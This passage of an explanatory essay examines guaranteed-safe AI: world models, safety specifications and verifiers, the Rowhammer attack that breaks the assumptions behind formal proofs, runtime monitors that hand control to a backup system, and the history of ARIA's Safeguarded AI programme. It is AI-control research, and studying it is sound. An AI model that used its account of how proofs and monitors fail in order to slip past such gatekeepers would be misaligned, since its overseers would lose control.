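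That might be enough to find roughly where a new model represents "diamond". It is weaker evidence that two models would agree about carbon-14 or a good glass copy, and a machine searching hard for a high score is likely to find such borderline cases. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* points out that people learn one another's concepts from very few examples and can tell when somebody has "got it", but people also have similar brains and lives.

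### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want to keep the vocabulary explicit and prove that a system is safe within it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects in terms of that model;
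- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One ranking orders world models by how much safety each kind would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can read. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, though AI may have helped write it. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Different parts of one system can have different levels, so engineers might model a sensor much more rigorously than the people around it.

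Some specifications would use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define, so reasoning shortcuts could undermine the proofs.

A proof also holds in reality only while the world model fits. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that electrical interference changes bits in a neighbouring row. If a proof assumes that a bit changes only when a program writes to it, its vocabulary lacks this event, just as the axioms about the gun lacked unloading.

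A more general version of the objection is that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A guarantee over 1,000 steps is 99.9% reliable if ε is one in a million, but only 37% reliable if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but the proof doesn't supply ε. Engineers who had never heard of Rowhammer would have chosen too small a number. An ontological crisis is a case in which the model's vocabulary can't describe what goes wrong.

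They also argue that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This seems right, but the AI's model might be as unreadable as the predictor in the vault, in which case people could not audit it at level 3. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of possible actions and proving safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict anyone exactly, but if the range is wide enough, there may be very little that the AI can provably do safely.

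They also reply, more convincingly, that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A self-driving car could have a monitor that checks whether those assumptions still hold on the road and hands control to a simpler backup system when they don't. A monitor couldn't do this with only a record of a million safe miles, because the record leaves its assumptions unstated. But the monitor can detect only what its sensors can distinguish, so it wouldn't help with the glass copy.

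### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is a £59 million programme launched by Dalrymple and funded by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. That demonstration was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers".

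The programme has changed a great deal since it began in mid-2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected, so it no longer made sense to pay a team to train specialised ones. The programme moved the £18 million for that work into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now a technical adviser. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

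According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also cancelled its second round of funding for physical applications and is concentrating on cybersecurity. Eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The earlier projects on physical systems, including one on the supply of medicines, can continue until their scheduled end. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

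Cybersecurity is well suited to proofs because people designed the systems and a programming language largely fixes what a program does. Ammann cites a DARPA programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that anyone can write an adequate world model of a hospital or an economy. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, medical devices and scientific models, and lists the speed of that extension as one of the programme's open questions.
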